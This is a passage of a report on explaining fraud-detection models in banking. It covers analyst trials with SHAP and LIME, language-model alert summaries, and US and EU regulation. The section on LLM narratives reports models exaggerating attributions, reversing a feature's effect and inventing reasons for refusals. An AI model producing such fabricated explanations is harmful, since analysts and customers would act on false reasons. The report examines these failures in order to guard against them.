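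where $V_{\text{missed}}$ is the total value of the frauds that analysts approved, $V_{\text{blocked}}$ the value of the genuine payments they declined, and $V_{\text{genuine}}$ the value of all genuine payments. A genuine customer is worth the payment plus three times as much in later purchases, hence the 4. Declining a genuine payment loses the sale half the time and the customer a tenth of the time, which gives 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. If frauds and genuine payments were equally large, approving everything would lose about 13%, so by this measure the analysts were worth having.

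The fraud rate explains part of the difference between the trials. If the analysts in the first trial had caught the same share of frauds and wrongly declined the same share of genuine payments in a sample with 15% fraud, they would have been right about 77% of the time with data alone, 72% with the score, and 78% to 80% with an explanation. Data alone would no longer have come first, but the score would still have lowered accuracy, whereas it raised accuracy in the second trial. This remaining difference may be due to chance, since the first trial had only 200 payments each for data alone and the score, and the drop was only weakly significant (p = 0.08). The analysts may also have misjudged a sample with far more fraud than they were used to.

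The second trial is the better guide, but it doesn't prove that explanations are useless. Of about 75 frauds in each condition, the analysts caught roughly 37 with the score alone and 29 with SHAP, a difference that could easily be chance. The conditions also ran one after another, with data alone first and the placebos last, and the share of payments the analysts approved rose from 72% to 86% over that time. Some of the apparent effect of explanations on decisions may therefore be the analysts becoming more lenient. The slowdown is harder to dismiss, because practice should have made them faster.

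Neither trial used attention weights or a model that reads a sequence of events. The explanations divided a random forest's score among fields, but an analyst might find it more useful to know which past event to open. In interviews after the second trial, one analyst asked for something close to this, an interface that put the important details in one window to avoid scrolling. Such an interface could in principle use attention weights to select those details, but it could also use a fixed rule such as "show every change of device or address", and a trial would need to compare the two.

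The analysts' impressions were a poor guide to their performance. They felt sure of 12% of their decisions with data alone, 24% with the score, and 27% to 36% with real explanations. They were most confident with LIME but also lost the most revenue with it, though the difference in revenue was not significant. In the first trial, the same three people had liked LIME least, probably because its explanations were repetitive, with one field appearing in 90% of them.

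### When the model is wrong

*Over-reliance* means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. For a fraud analyst, this usually means confirming a false alarm. Both trials used payments the model was unsure about, so they provide little evidence about errors the model makes with high confidence.

*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) tested whether people could tell correct alerts from false ones. In the first experiment, 102 students judged a model's predictions that particular people earned more than $50,000 a year. The students were right 59% of the time without SHAP values and 61% with them, and a further test ruled out a difference of more than five percentage points. Their written comments suggest that this was because they took an explanation that matched their intuition as evidence that the prediction was correct.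 Judging predictions this way catches errors that come with strange explanations but misses false alarms that look like typical fraud.

Experience may offer some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, reports that such suggestions led people to wrong answers whether they came as a label alone, with highlighted text or with written reasoning. When the AI was wrong and gave only a label, tutors answered wrongly in 66% of cases and lay people in 76%. With written reasoning alone, the two groups did not differ significantly. Highlighting, the format closest to attention weights on a screen, had no notable effect on over-reliance.

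*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) suggests that people pay more attention to explanations that surprise them, so an analyst may skim a familiar-looking explanation of an account takeover. Incentives also affect whether people look at explanations. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, people acting as loan officers could see explanations revealing that the AI penalised women or non-White borrowers. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they sought out the predictions but avoided the explanations. An analyst whose manager counts cases per hour might similarly prefer not to learn that an alert depended on the customer's age.

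At least one result from a related job is encouraging. *ContextBuddy* (2025) describes an assistant that directs people to the relevant features of computer security alerts. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 86.5% in one assisted condition, percentages consistent with 13 participants each judging four alerts. Nobody recognised the false alarm unaided, but seven of the 13 did with help. In a second assisted condition, accuracy stayed at 65.4% and nobody recognised the false alarm. Participants experienced this second condition as two versions of the tool, one with all the features and one with only the most relevant. The study is very small, but it suggests that leaving information out can help more than adding an explanation.

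### Turning attributions into prose

Some banks now use a language model to write the explanation. At OCBC, Zhang and colleagues first showed analysts charts of SHAP values, but the analysts found them slow to interpret. A language model now takes the customer's score and the ten largest SHAP values and writes a short list of red flags, such as a sudden rise in incoming money, in place of variable names and numbers. Each red flag comes with a reason and the fields that support it.

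The analysts said these summaries reduced their mental effort. The share of alerts they confirmed as mules also rose, from 61% under the bank's old rules to 89%. Alerts increased from 211 to 302 a month, so confirmed mules rose from roughly 129 to 269 a month. However, the bank had also replaced the rules with a new detection model, and no group of analysts worked without the summaries, so the improvement can't be credited to the summaries. The analysts who read the summaries also decide which alerts count as confirmed, so summaries that made them too trusting would raise the confirmation rate too.

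Zhang and colleagues had evaluators score three language models' summaries of 20 alerts. The model they chose averaged 4.2 out of 5 for factual accuracy and 2.9 for completeness. The most common errors across the three models included exaggerating SHAP values, occasionally by a factor of ten, and misreading ratios of incoming to outgoing money. All 20 alerts were for confirmed money mules, so the test doesn't show what the summaries look like for an innocent customer. A format made up of red flags also has no obvious place for evidence that lowered the fraud score.

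The most dangerous errors may be those that reverse a feature's effect, because they can sound right. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) calls them plausible falsehoods. On German credit data, for example, having no checking account counted in the applicant's favour according to SHAP, but language models tended to describe it as a risk. The models stated at least 90% of the field values correctly on every dataset, so an analyst who checked only those values would usually find nothing wrong. When nothing in the input seemed to justify a refusal, the models sometimes invented a reason.

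People also misread whether a feature raises or lowers risk. Zhang and colleagues report that low account activity pushed SHAP values down, which means lower risk in their chart, but they conclude that inactive accounts are the stronger sign of a money mule.

A wrong summary can do more harm than a wrong table because, as *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) points out, readers prefer the prose. That study built a credit-risk system in the recommended way, but the system's summaries failed even a minimal check of faithfulness. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without checking their accuracy or logic.

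### Accurate about the weights, or about the reasons

Software can catch many of these errors. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), one program extracts each field's rank, direction and value from the text and compares them with the SHAP table, and another sends corrections back to the writer. This comparison would catch a tenfold exaggeration. But as *How good is my story?* (2024) notes, a summary that matches the table is faithful to the model only if the table is. Likewise, a summary that matches the attention weights is faithful to the model only if the weights are.

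The three-event history from the earlier sections shows the difference. The login had a weight of 0.6, the change of details 0.3 and the payment 0.1, and the history scored 0.41. A language model might write any of these sentences:

| Sentence in the summary | How to check it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "The login received the largest attention weight." | Read the weights | True |
| "The login was the main reason for the alert." | Remove the login and score the history again | False: the score rises to 0.875 |
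| "The customer changed their details before paying." | Look at the customer's record | True |

The second sentence sounds like a restatement of the first, and a language model asked to explain an alert in plain English could easily write the second in place of the first. Someone checking the text against the attention weights would miss the mistake unless they treated "main reason" as a claim that needs its own test.

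In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) propose stricter requirements for money-laundering alerts. The language model has to cite its evidence and list contradicting and missing evidence separately. The system then makes small, plausible changes to the case and checks that the recommendation and its reasons change coherently. These checks are useful, but they test the language model's own recommendation, not whether its text correctly explains a separate fraud model's score.

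A language model that investigates cases itself can also produce a good argument for the wrong answer. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (Sharma, 2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B, an older open-weight model, on 60 artificial cases where a fraud classifier's prediction was uncertain. The language model could look up the transaction, the classifier's score with its SHAP values, the accounts involved, and similar past cases. It was right in 39 cases, while applying a threshold of 0.5 to the classifier's score was right in 43. The two methods disagreed in eight cases, and the language model was wrong in six of them.

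In one of those six, the classifier gave a fraudulent withdrawal a score of 0.677. The language model's transcript listed the score as the strongest evidence and included the fact that nine different senders had paid into the destination account. The model still classified the withdrawal as legitimate, because the most similar past case was legitimate. All eight disagreements followed this pattern. Eight cases are too few to show that the language model was worse than the threshold, and a newer one might well do better. The transcripts did let Sharma find the faulty step, but fraud analysts can do the same only if they check the evidence as well as the conclusion. *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026) found that crime analysts often check AI suggestions against their own traditional analysis.

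### Attention weights in suspicious activity reports

If the analyst confirms the suspicion, the bank may have to file a confidential suspicious activity report. These reports are slow to write and inconsistent, according to *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025), so drafting them is an obvious use for language models. In *Co-Investigator AI* (2025), one program writes a draft, another checks it against reporting rules, and a human investigator revises it.

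*SCAFDS*, published in May 2026, goes further by using attention weights as part of the evidence for the draft. Its record has three layers: SHAP values for the transaction, links between banks, and attention weights over the states of a recurrent network. Each statement in the report is supposed to be supported by a number above a threshold. A statement about past behaviour needs an attention weight above 0.063, twice the average weight in a history of 32 events.

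*SCAFDS* reports as its main result that 60% of statements can be traced to such a number, but this figure mostly reflects how the thresholds were set. The rate in the attention layer was 100%. The evaluation there used four time steps, and four weights that sum to one must include at least one of 0.25 or more, so every statement would pass the threshold even if the weights were equal. The SHAP layer's threshold selects the top 30% of values, and its rate was 30%. The rate for links between banks was 50%, and the 60% is the average of the three rates. *SCAFDS* describes it as the share of statements traceable across all three layers simultaneously, but that share could not be higher than 30%, the lowest of the three rates.

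The design is also meant to suppress any statement not supported by a number, which is hard to reconcile with 40% of statements being untraceable. Two other results are probably more informative. Only 57.7% of the details in the reports, such as amounts and dates, were correct, and only 58.7% of the reports contained all five required fields.

Even if the threshold were selective, the weights would not be evidence of why the model gave a score. The login in the example has a weight of 0.6 and easily passes the threshold, although it lowered the score. In *SCAFDS*, each weight also applies to a recurrent state that mixes several events, so a large weight doesn't identify a single transaction. The SHAP values come from a separate LightGBM model, so a report could present one model's SHAP values and another's attention weights as a single explanation. *SCAFDS* includes no deletion test that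 could show whether the highlighted events affected the score.

The record can support a modest statement, such as that the network gave a particular time step a weight of 0.4. This could help someone reconstruct how the software produced a draft. The authorities who receive the report need to know what the customer did, and the bank can show that by citing the transactions themselves.

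## What explanations can prove to model validators, auditors and supervisors

Validators, auditors and supervisors have to judge how a bank's fraud model behaves over millions of payments, whereas an analyst handles one alert at a time. They can answer very few of their questions from attention weights. For most, they have to alter the model's inputs or compare its scores with actual outcomes.

### Who checks what

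Suppose a bank's screen highlights three past events for every alert. The model validator should test whether those events affected the score. The internal auditor then checks that the validator did this properly, that somebody fixed the problems, and that analysts use the highlights only for purposes the tests support. The supervisor looks at the evidence from both and decides whether the bank has the risk under control.

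The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, divides the work inside the bank in much the same way. The agencies want "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get a model changed. Internal auditors evaluate whether the bank's checks are rigorous and whether staff follow its policies, and generally don't repeat the validation.

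An auditor who opens twenty alerts and finds the highlighted events convincing learns very little, because this shows only that the explanations are plausible. The auditor would learn more by asking for the validator's deletion tests, including the alerts where removing the highlighted events did not change the prediction, and by finding out what the bank did about those alerts.

US regulators now also ask about AI in routine bank examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks and that their umbrella group has published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners to use.

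### What the US guidance of April 2026 asks for

The agencies issued the joint guidance on 17 April 2026, as SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC. It replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 model risk guidance, and a 2021 statement on models used for anti-money-laundering compliance. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and a bank won't face supervisory criticism just for departing from it. A bank therefore can't fail an examination under this guidance simply because it has no explanation for its fraud scores. The agencies can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices.

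To validate a model's *conceptual soundness*, the bank assesses and documents its design, the choice of data and the developers' tests. The agencies recognise that evaluating the theory behind a model isn't always practical, and suggest "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" as alternatives. This is the only mention of interpretability in the guidance. Since either alternative is enough, a bank could validate an attention network by comparing it with an additive model, without looking at the attention weights.

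Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the OCC, in its 2021 handbook on model risk, expected banks to determine whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its particular use, and told examiners to assess whether the bank's risk ratings took explainability into account. The OCC withdrew that handbook in *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the new guidance. The new guidance contains no equivalent of either point.

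The guidance still gives validators a good reason to test attention weights. The agencies advise additional analysis when a bank extends a model beyond its original use. A network computes attention weights to produce a score. A bank that copies them into case files as reasons for alerts is putting them to a new use, which evidence of the score's accuracy doesn't cover. The agencies don't mention attention, so this is an interpretation, but it seems a natural one.

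The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A neural network that scores payments clearly fits this definition, and an American Banker opinion piece, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, lists fraud detection among the uses the guidance governs. A hand-written rule that blocks every payment over $10,000 from a new device doesn't fit, because the agencies exclude deterministic rules with no statistical theory behind them. The short rule lists that Martins and colleagues learned from past payments probably fit.

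KernelSHAP fits a linear model of its own, so it might count as a model too. A bank that shows KernelSHAP's output to analysts may therefore have to validate both KernelSHAP and the fraud model.

### The scorer and the narrator

The agencies left generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions themselves) out of the guidance because both are new and changing quickly. If a US bank has a language model summarise its scoring model's alerts, as OCBC does, the guidance covers the scoring model but not the language model, even though the analyst may read only the language model's text.

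The gap could matter a good deal. Suppose the attribution is faithful for 90% of alerts and the language model reports it correctly 90% of the time. If the two errors are independent, the analyst gets a correct account for only about 81% of alerts. A validator who tested only the scorer and its attribution would report 90%.

It is less clear how the exclusion applies to pretrained transaction models. Those that predict a customer's next payment, such as the Italian bank's, resemble generative AI in some ways, and the guidance doesn't define "generative". A network that a bank uses only to produce a fraud score seems to belong with the ordinary models, regardless of how it was pretrained, but the bank could argue otherwise to avoid validation.

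Systems outside the guidance still need controls, and the agencies expect a bank's own risk management to determine them. According to Regulatory Council's *Bank AI Audits*, a compliance blog post, the main danger is that a bank marks a tool as outside model risk management, and then nobody in operational risk owns it, nobody has investigated the vendor, and there is no record of who approved it. An auditor who finds a language model writing alert summaries could start by asking who owns it, whether anyone has investigated the vendor, and who approved it.

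In November 2026 the OCC (2026) published a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of "super intelligence", its new term for AI, including for fraud detection. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, and the April guidance still covers the rest. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that the framework sets no expectations for banks but indicates what examiners may consider. Explainability is one factor a bank may use to assess a system's risk.

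Under this framework, the classification can depend more on the consequences of a failure, how much authority the bank gives the system and how closely people oversee it than on technical sophistication. A simple agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model used only for internal drafting. If analysts release or block payments mainly because of a language model's alert summaries, the model's mistakes affect customers almost as directly as the scorer's do, even though it might look like a drafting aid under the framework.

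In April the agencies also planned a request for information about banks' use of AI. The OCC said it would follow "in the near future", but it had apparently not appeared by early December 2026.

### When the bank buys its model

Vendors may keep their code, data and methods secret, but the agencies still expect the bank to understand the product's design, development data and performance, and to keep checking its results. If a vendor's screen highlights three events, the bank can't confirm that these events had the highest attention weights, let alone assume that they drove the score.

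The bank can still run a deletion test on a vendor's model if it can submit an altered history and get a score back. Some services, such as Ant International's, look up the history themselves when a payment arrives, so a bank using one could change only the details of the latest payment. It would need a test service that accepts complete histories, and the best time to ask for one is before signing the contract.

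Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found that regulators treat this lack of information very differently. The 2011 US guidance let banks rely more on benchmarking and on sensitivity analysis, which measures how the output responds to changed inputs. Japan's principles accept validation based on the best available information. Under the standards of the central bank of the United Arab Emirates, a third-party model is not fit for purpose if the firm doesn't fully understand it. A strict reading would rule out most neural networks a bank could buy. It would also affect many firms. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, half of the respondents said that, because of third-party models, they only partly understood the AI technologies they used.

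US expectations may change again. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) shows that four agencies were still collecting comments in November on new guidance for vendors.

### Accepting a model that is hard to explain

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list five limitations of explanation techniques in a paper for the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that works with financial supervisors. They had methods such as SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals in mind and don't discuss attention, but all five also apply to attention weights. The examples in the right-hand column are not theirs.

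| Limitation | What it could look like in fraud detection |
|---|---|
| Inaccuracy: the explanation doesn't represent the model's actual decision | The screen highlights a login that lowered the score |
| Instability: a small change in the input changes the explanation drastically | One more login in the history puts a different event at the top of the list |
| Inability to generalise: the explanation doesn't hold for a broader population | A pattern found in one country's alerts doesn't hold in another's |
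| No ground truth: there is no accepted measure of correctness | Two deletion tests with different replacement events favour different methods |
| Misleading interpretations: a misleading explanation looks plausible | A familiar takeover pattern hides the effect of the customer's age |

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think that allowing only models people can interpret could stop banks from using better tools to manage risk. They also find it ironic that, under existing rules, explainability matters most for the models that lack it, because a model that is hard to explain gets a higher risk rating, which brings stricter requirements.

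As a first step, they suggest that developers justify choosing a complex model by comparing it with simpler ones in a variety of scenarios. A regulator could then allow a model that falls only slightly short of its explainability standard, provided that the model's performance is "unambiguously and significantly better". In return, the bank would have to add safeguards, such as frequent stability tests, monitoring, human oversight, and automatic circuit breakers that stop the model in extreme situations. For uses that could seriously harm the bank or its customers, the bank should also be ready to withdraw the model quickly.

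The argument is fairly strong for fraud detection, where performance is measurable and poor performance loses money every day. A regulator could ask for evidence like Ant's online comparison of its transformer with the older tree-based model, ideally with a readable model added to the comparison.

The safeguards are less convincing. Stability tests can catch a model that overreacts to trivial changes, but they can miss one that consistently treats older customers worse. Human oversight depends on what reviewers notice, and the online retailer's analysts missed many frauds even with explanations. If a circuit breaker stops the model when alerts suddenly surge, a large fraud attack could trigger it just when the bank needs the model. The bank would need a fallback, probably its old rules, and would have to test that as well.

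Explanations are still needed. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that a complex model may need several explanation methods, because a single one may not be informative enough for every reader. They also expect that supervisors will need training to understand what banks submit.

### Britain, Canada and Singapore

Regulators in other countries mentioned explainability more directly, at least in the documents that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed in September 2025. Under the British Prudential Regulation Authority's 2023 principles, a lack of explainability is one of the factors that make a model complex, and banks should understand a model's merits and limitations and explain them to its users. A British bank with a transformer scorer should therefore expect to give it a higher complexity rating, and to tell its analysts if the highlighted events are not reliable reasons for the score.

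Canada's regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, went further in a November 2023 draft, under which validators were to make sure that relevant stakeholders could understand the model. Attention weights could make this requirement too easy to satisfy. A list of three highlighted events is easy to understand, and a validator who tested only for understanding might approve it even if those events had no effect on the score.

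Under the Monetary Authority of Singapore's principles, customers should be able to ask about AI-driven decisions, appeal against them and request a review. In 2024 the Authority observed that there were no established methods for explaining generative AI outputs, and that for some of its newer uses banks had no readily available correct answers to test against. Alert summaries are a partial exception, because a bank can compare the text with the customer's record and with the attribution the language model received, although this doesn't check the attribution itself.

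### Which evidence answers which question

Auditors ask specific questions about a fraud model, and each question requires different evidence. In this table, *outcome testing* means comparing the model's alerts with what turned out to be fraud. The US guidance calls this outcomes analysis.

| Question | Attention weights | Deletion test | Shapley values | Outcome testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was this event in the model's input? | Yes, if the bank stored each weight with the event's identifier | Only if removing the event changes the score | Only if the value is clearly different from zero | No |
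| Did it drive the score? | Only in a model that averages event scores, and only together with those scores | Yes, for the chosen replacement, though repeated events can hide one another | Partly: they give a share of the score relative to a background | No |
| Does the model use age? | No: a low weight proves nothing | Yes, if changing only the age changes a score | Suggestive, depending on how the method fills in absent fields | No |
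| Does it work equally well for different customers? | No | No | No, but they can suggest which groups to compare | Yes, with enough cases and reliable labels |
| Was the alert right? | No | No | No | Yes, once the bank knows whether the payment was fraud |

In most networks, an auditor can use attention weights to answer only the first question, and the stored input is better evidence even for that. If the model received only the latest 100 events, event 101 has no weight and can't have affected the score directly. It may still have affected the score through a summary field, such as the number of payments this month, so the auditor also needs to see how the bank calculated those fields.

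The question about age shows why an auditor should start with the model itself. The list of input fields shows whether the model receives the customer's age. If it does, the validator can take 10,000 randomly chosen payments, change only the age in each, and score them again. One changed score proves that the model uses age. If no score changes, a standard approximation gives 95% confidence that at most $3/n$ of similar payments would be affected, where $n$ is the number of payments tested. For 10,000 payments, that is 0.03%. This limit applies only to the ages the validator tried.

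A low attention weight or Shapley value for age supports no such conclusion, since developers can manipulate both.

A model that never receives the customer's age can still treat older customers worse, and detecting this by comparing error rates takes many cases. Suppose the model wrongly flags 4% of genuine payments by younger customers and 5% of those by older ones. With 500 genuine payments from each group, there would typically be 20 false alarms for younger customers and 25 for older ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 from each group, there would typically be 400 and 500, a difference of about 3.4 standard errors. A computer can count the false alarms among that many payments in seconds, but no auditor could read that many explanations.

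Outcome testing also has a weakness in fraud detection, because a bank that blocks a payment often never learns whether it was fraudulent. Suppose a bank blocks 100 payments, of which 30 are fraudulent. Half of the 70 genuine customers complain, and the bank counts every payment without a complaint as fraud. It will record a precision of 65% when the true figure is 30%. If older customers complain less often, the bank will also underestimate how often it wrongly blocks them, and the comparison between age groups will look better than it should. Contacting a random sample of customers whose payments were blocked would give the bank more reliable labels.

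### Records that let someone check an explanation later

A customer may dispute a block months later, when the bank has retrained its model and the customer's history has grown. The US guidance covers documentation only in general terms and doesn't ask banks to keep an explanation for each alert. To reproduce one, a bank would need to keep:

- the history exactly as the model read it, including the order of events, their identifiers, and summary fields such as payment counts as they stood at the time
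- the exact version of the model, and of the code that prepared its inputs
- the score, the threshold, the company rules in force, and the final decision
- for attention weights, the layer and heads they came from, how the software combined them, and any event scores
- for Shapley values, the method, the background data, the number of sampled sets, the random seed, and how the method grouped old events
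- for a written summary, the version and settings of the language model, its instructions, and the text exactly as the analyst saw it
- what the analyst decided, when, and whether this overruled the model

The first item is the easiest to get wrong, because a history rebuilt from the bank's main database may differ from the one the model used. An event can happen before the payment but reach the database after the model has scored the payment, or a lookup can time out and may leave the model with an incomplete history. The rebuilt history would then contain events that the model never saw, and recalculating the attention weights would assign weights to them.

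If the bank keeps the input and model version used for a prediction, it can recompute the attention weights when someone asks and doesn't need to store them all. A history of 100 events with 57 fields each has 5,700 values, far fewer than the weights even a small transformer computes from it. The bank should still save the few weights it displayed, because small numerical differences between computers could reverse the order of two events with nearly equal weights.

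Shapley values need more care, since Bento and colleagues found that two runs of TimeSHAP on the same alert can differ considerably. Without the random seed, an auditor who got a different result couldn't tell whether someone had altered the record or the method had drawn different samples.

For language models, Morrison Foerster note that the OCC's framework extends data governance to what the system creates, including prompts, outputs and logs. Saving the final text is especially important because a language model can write a different summary the next time from the same Shapley values. If the vendor has since replaced the model, the saved text may be the only evidence of what the analyst read before deciding.

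## What the law requires to be explained when fraud is suspected

In the EU, data protection law can give a customer the right to an explanation when software alone blocks a payment. The newer AI Act adds almost nothing to that right. US law requires a bank to give specific reasons for refusing credit, but usually not for refusing a payment. In both the EU and the US, a bank that reports its suspicion to the authorities must not tell the customer about the report.

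### Fraud detection under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies its strictest rules for permitted systems to those it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists uses that count as high-risk. Fraud detection is not one of them, although people often claim it is. Point 5(b) covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or give them a credit score, but excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

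Most payment fraud models wouldn't need the exception. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation on 19 May, the list in Annex III is exhaustive. A model that scores card payments estimates whether a payment is genuine, not whether the customer could repay a loan, so point 5(b) doesn't cover it. The exception matters more when a bank checks credit applications, and the Commission's typical example is a tool that spots forged identity documents or income statements.

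The table shows how the draft would apply to several systems. The first row is an inference from the draft, and the others follow its text or the examples on the European Commission's *Essential Services* page.

| System | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scores card payments for fraud | No | Doesn't assess creditworthiness |
| Detects forged documents in loan applications | No | Fraud exception |
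| Sets credit scores for loans and also flags fraud | Yes | Credit scoring is not secondary to fraud detection |
| Monitors accounts for money laundering | No, unless it also serves to assess creditworthiness | Outside point 5(b), though the fraud exception doesn't cover it |
| Prices life insurance and also flags fraud | Yes | Point 5(c), on life and health insurance, has no fraud exception |
| Checks whether health insurance claims are valid | No | Handling claims is not risk assessment or pricing |
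| Flags applications for public benefits as possible fraud | Yes | Influences access to benefits |

When one system serves both purposes, the exception applies only if fraud detection is the main intended use. If it is, the system stays outside point 5(b) even if the bank later uses its output to assess creditworthiness. If the system is meant to produce credit scores that decide who gets a loan, it is high-risk whatever else it does. The bank then has to meet the high-risk requirements only for the credit scoring. William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the intended purpose depends on the instructions, the technical documentation and any promotional material. A vendor that advertises its fraud score as a good predictor of repayment could therefore change how the law classifies its product.

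The draft also treats connected systems as a single system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. Suppose a bank's fraud model gives a loan applicant a score of 0.9, and the lending model lowers the applicant's credit score because of it. The paragraph on fraud detection would keep the fraud model outside point 5(b), but the paragraph on connected systems could make the pair high-risk, and the draft doesn't clearly resolve this conflict. A cautious bank could settle the fraud question first and then assess creditworthiness without the fraud score.

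Life and health insurers can't use the exception. A fraud-detection feature inside a pricing system falls outside the high-risk category only if it is really a separate system. But a network used to detect fraud in health insurance claims, like the one Farbmacher and colleagues simulated, would probably not be high-risk, because it isn't used to price policies or decide who gets one.

The European Commission considers a system that flags possible fraud in public benefits claims high-risk because a flag can lead to further scrutiny, delay or refusal, even though a human case handler decides whether the claim is fraudulent. A fraud alert can have the same effects on a payment. The technology therefore doesn't determine the classification, and human review doesn't change it for either benefits or payments.

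### The delay and the right to an explanation

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and is in force, delays the high-risk rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A private firm's system that is already in use by the new date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), Parliament adopted the delay on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June.

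The guidelines, by contrast, were apparently still a draft in early December 2026. The consultation closed on 23 July, and Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a vendor's blog post, reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The final version could change the answers in the table, but even then only the EU's Court of Justice could give a binding interpretation of the Act.

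Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of a decision if it was based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, has legal or similarly significant effects, and in their view harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system must explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken" (European Commission, *Article 86*). Someone refused a mortgage because of their credit score could use this right, but it doesn't cover a fraud alert on a payment because the fraud model isn't high-risk.

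The right's start date is slightly unclear. Article 86 is in a chapter that the delay doesn't cover, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. The natural reading is that the right has no practical effect before then.

Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, takes this to refer mainly to data protection law, which therefore comes first even for credit scores. Of the two, only data protection law can help when a payment is blocked.

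### Automated decisions under data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A bank may make such decisions if a contract with the customer requires them, the customer explicitly consents, or a law authorises them. The GDPR's preamble mentions fraud prevention as a possible reason for such a law. Under Article 15, the customer can then request "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the bank normally has a month to answer.

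Not every blocked payment affects the customer significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. A refused €20 purchase that the customer immediately makes with another card probably doesn't, but a refused deposit on a house could. It also matters whether a person made the decision. In the European retail bank that Mestre and colleagues describe, software blocks some payments automatically and sends others to an analyst. Article 22 could apply to the automatic blocks, but not to the payments sent to analysts if the analysts really decide for themselves.

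The Court of Justice made this harder to avoid in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells banks scores predicting whether people will repay. A woman who had been refused a loan asked the agency how it had calculated her score. It told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

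The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to sign a contract. If it had ruled differently, neither company might have had to explain anything, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score and SCHUFA could have said that it hadn't refused the loan.

The SCHUFA case concerned credit, but its reasoning plausibly extends to fraud scores. A bank whose analysts confirm 99% of the model's recommendations after a few seconds each would struggle to show that the analysts make the decisions. A vendor that sells fraud scores could face the same argument as SCHUFA, at least if it decides how to use the customers' data. If it only processes data on the bank's instructions, the duty to explain stays with the bank. Either way, the bank should make sure its contract with the vendor gives it the information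 it would need to explain a decision.

### What the Court considers a useful explanation

In Dun & Bradstreet Austria, decided in February 2025, the Court explained what that answer has to contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because, according to an automated assessment, she wasn't creditworthy enough. She asked the company that had made the assessment, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, for the logic behind it.

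The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, and has to let her tell which of her personal data the company used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

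The explanation is meant to let people challenge the decision, so a practical test of attention weights is whether they help a customer do that. In the three-event history from the earlier sections, the login had the highest weight, and the score of 0.41 was just above the alert threshold of 0.4. A customer who received only a list of the weights would probably try to prove that the login was genuine. That wouldn't help, because the login had already lowered the score. The customer would need to show that they had changed their details themselves.

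A list of attention weights alone would therefore almost certainly not satisfy the Court's standard. It doesn't show whether an event counted for or against the customer, or what would have changed the outcome. It also doesn't include the threshold or any company rules behind the block. If the list covers only events, it leaves out fields such as age, which are personal data too.

The bank could give a better explanation from the same model:

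> Our system compares each payment with recent activity on the account. We stopped your transfer mainly because someone had changed your contact details shortly before it. Without that change, the transfer would have gone through.

The last sentence is true of the model because the score without the change of details is 0.20. The bank doesn't need to mention attention. If age or any other field had also noticeably influenced the score, the explanation should mention that.

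The Court also ruled that a company can't refuse an explanation just by claiming that its method is a trade secret. The company has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests of both sides and decides how much the customer may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access when it would reveal a trade secret.

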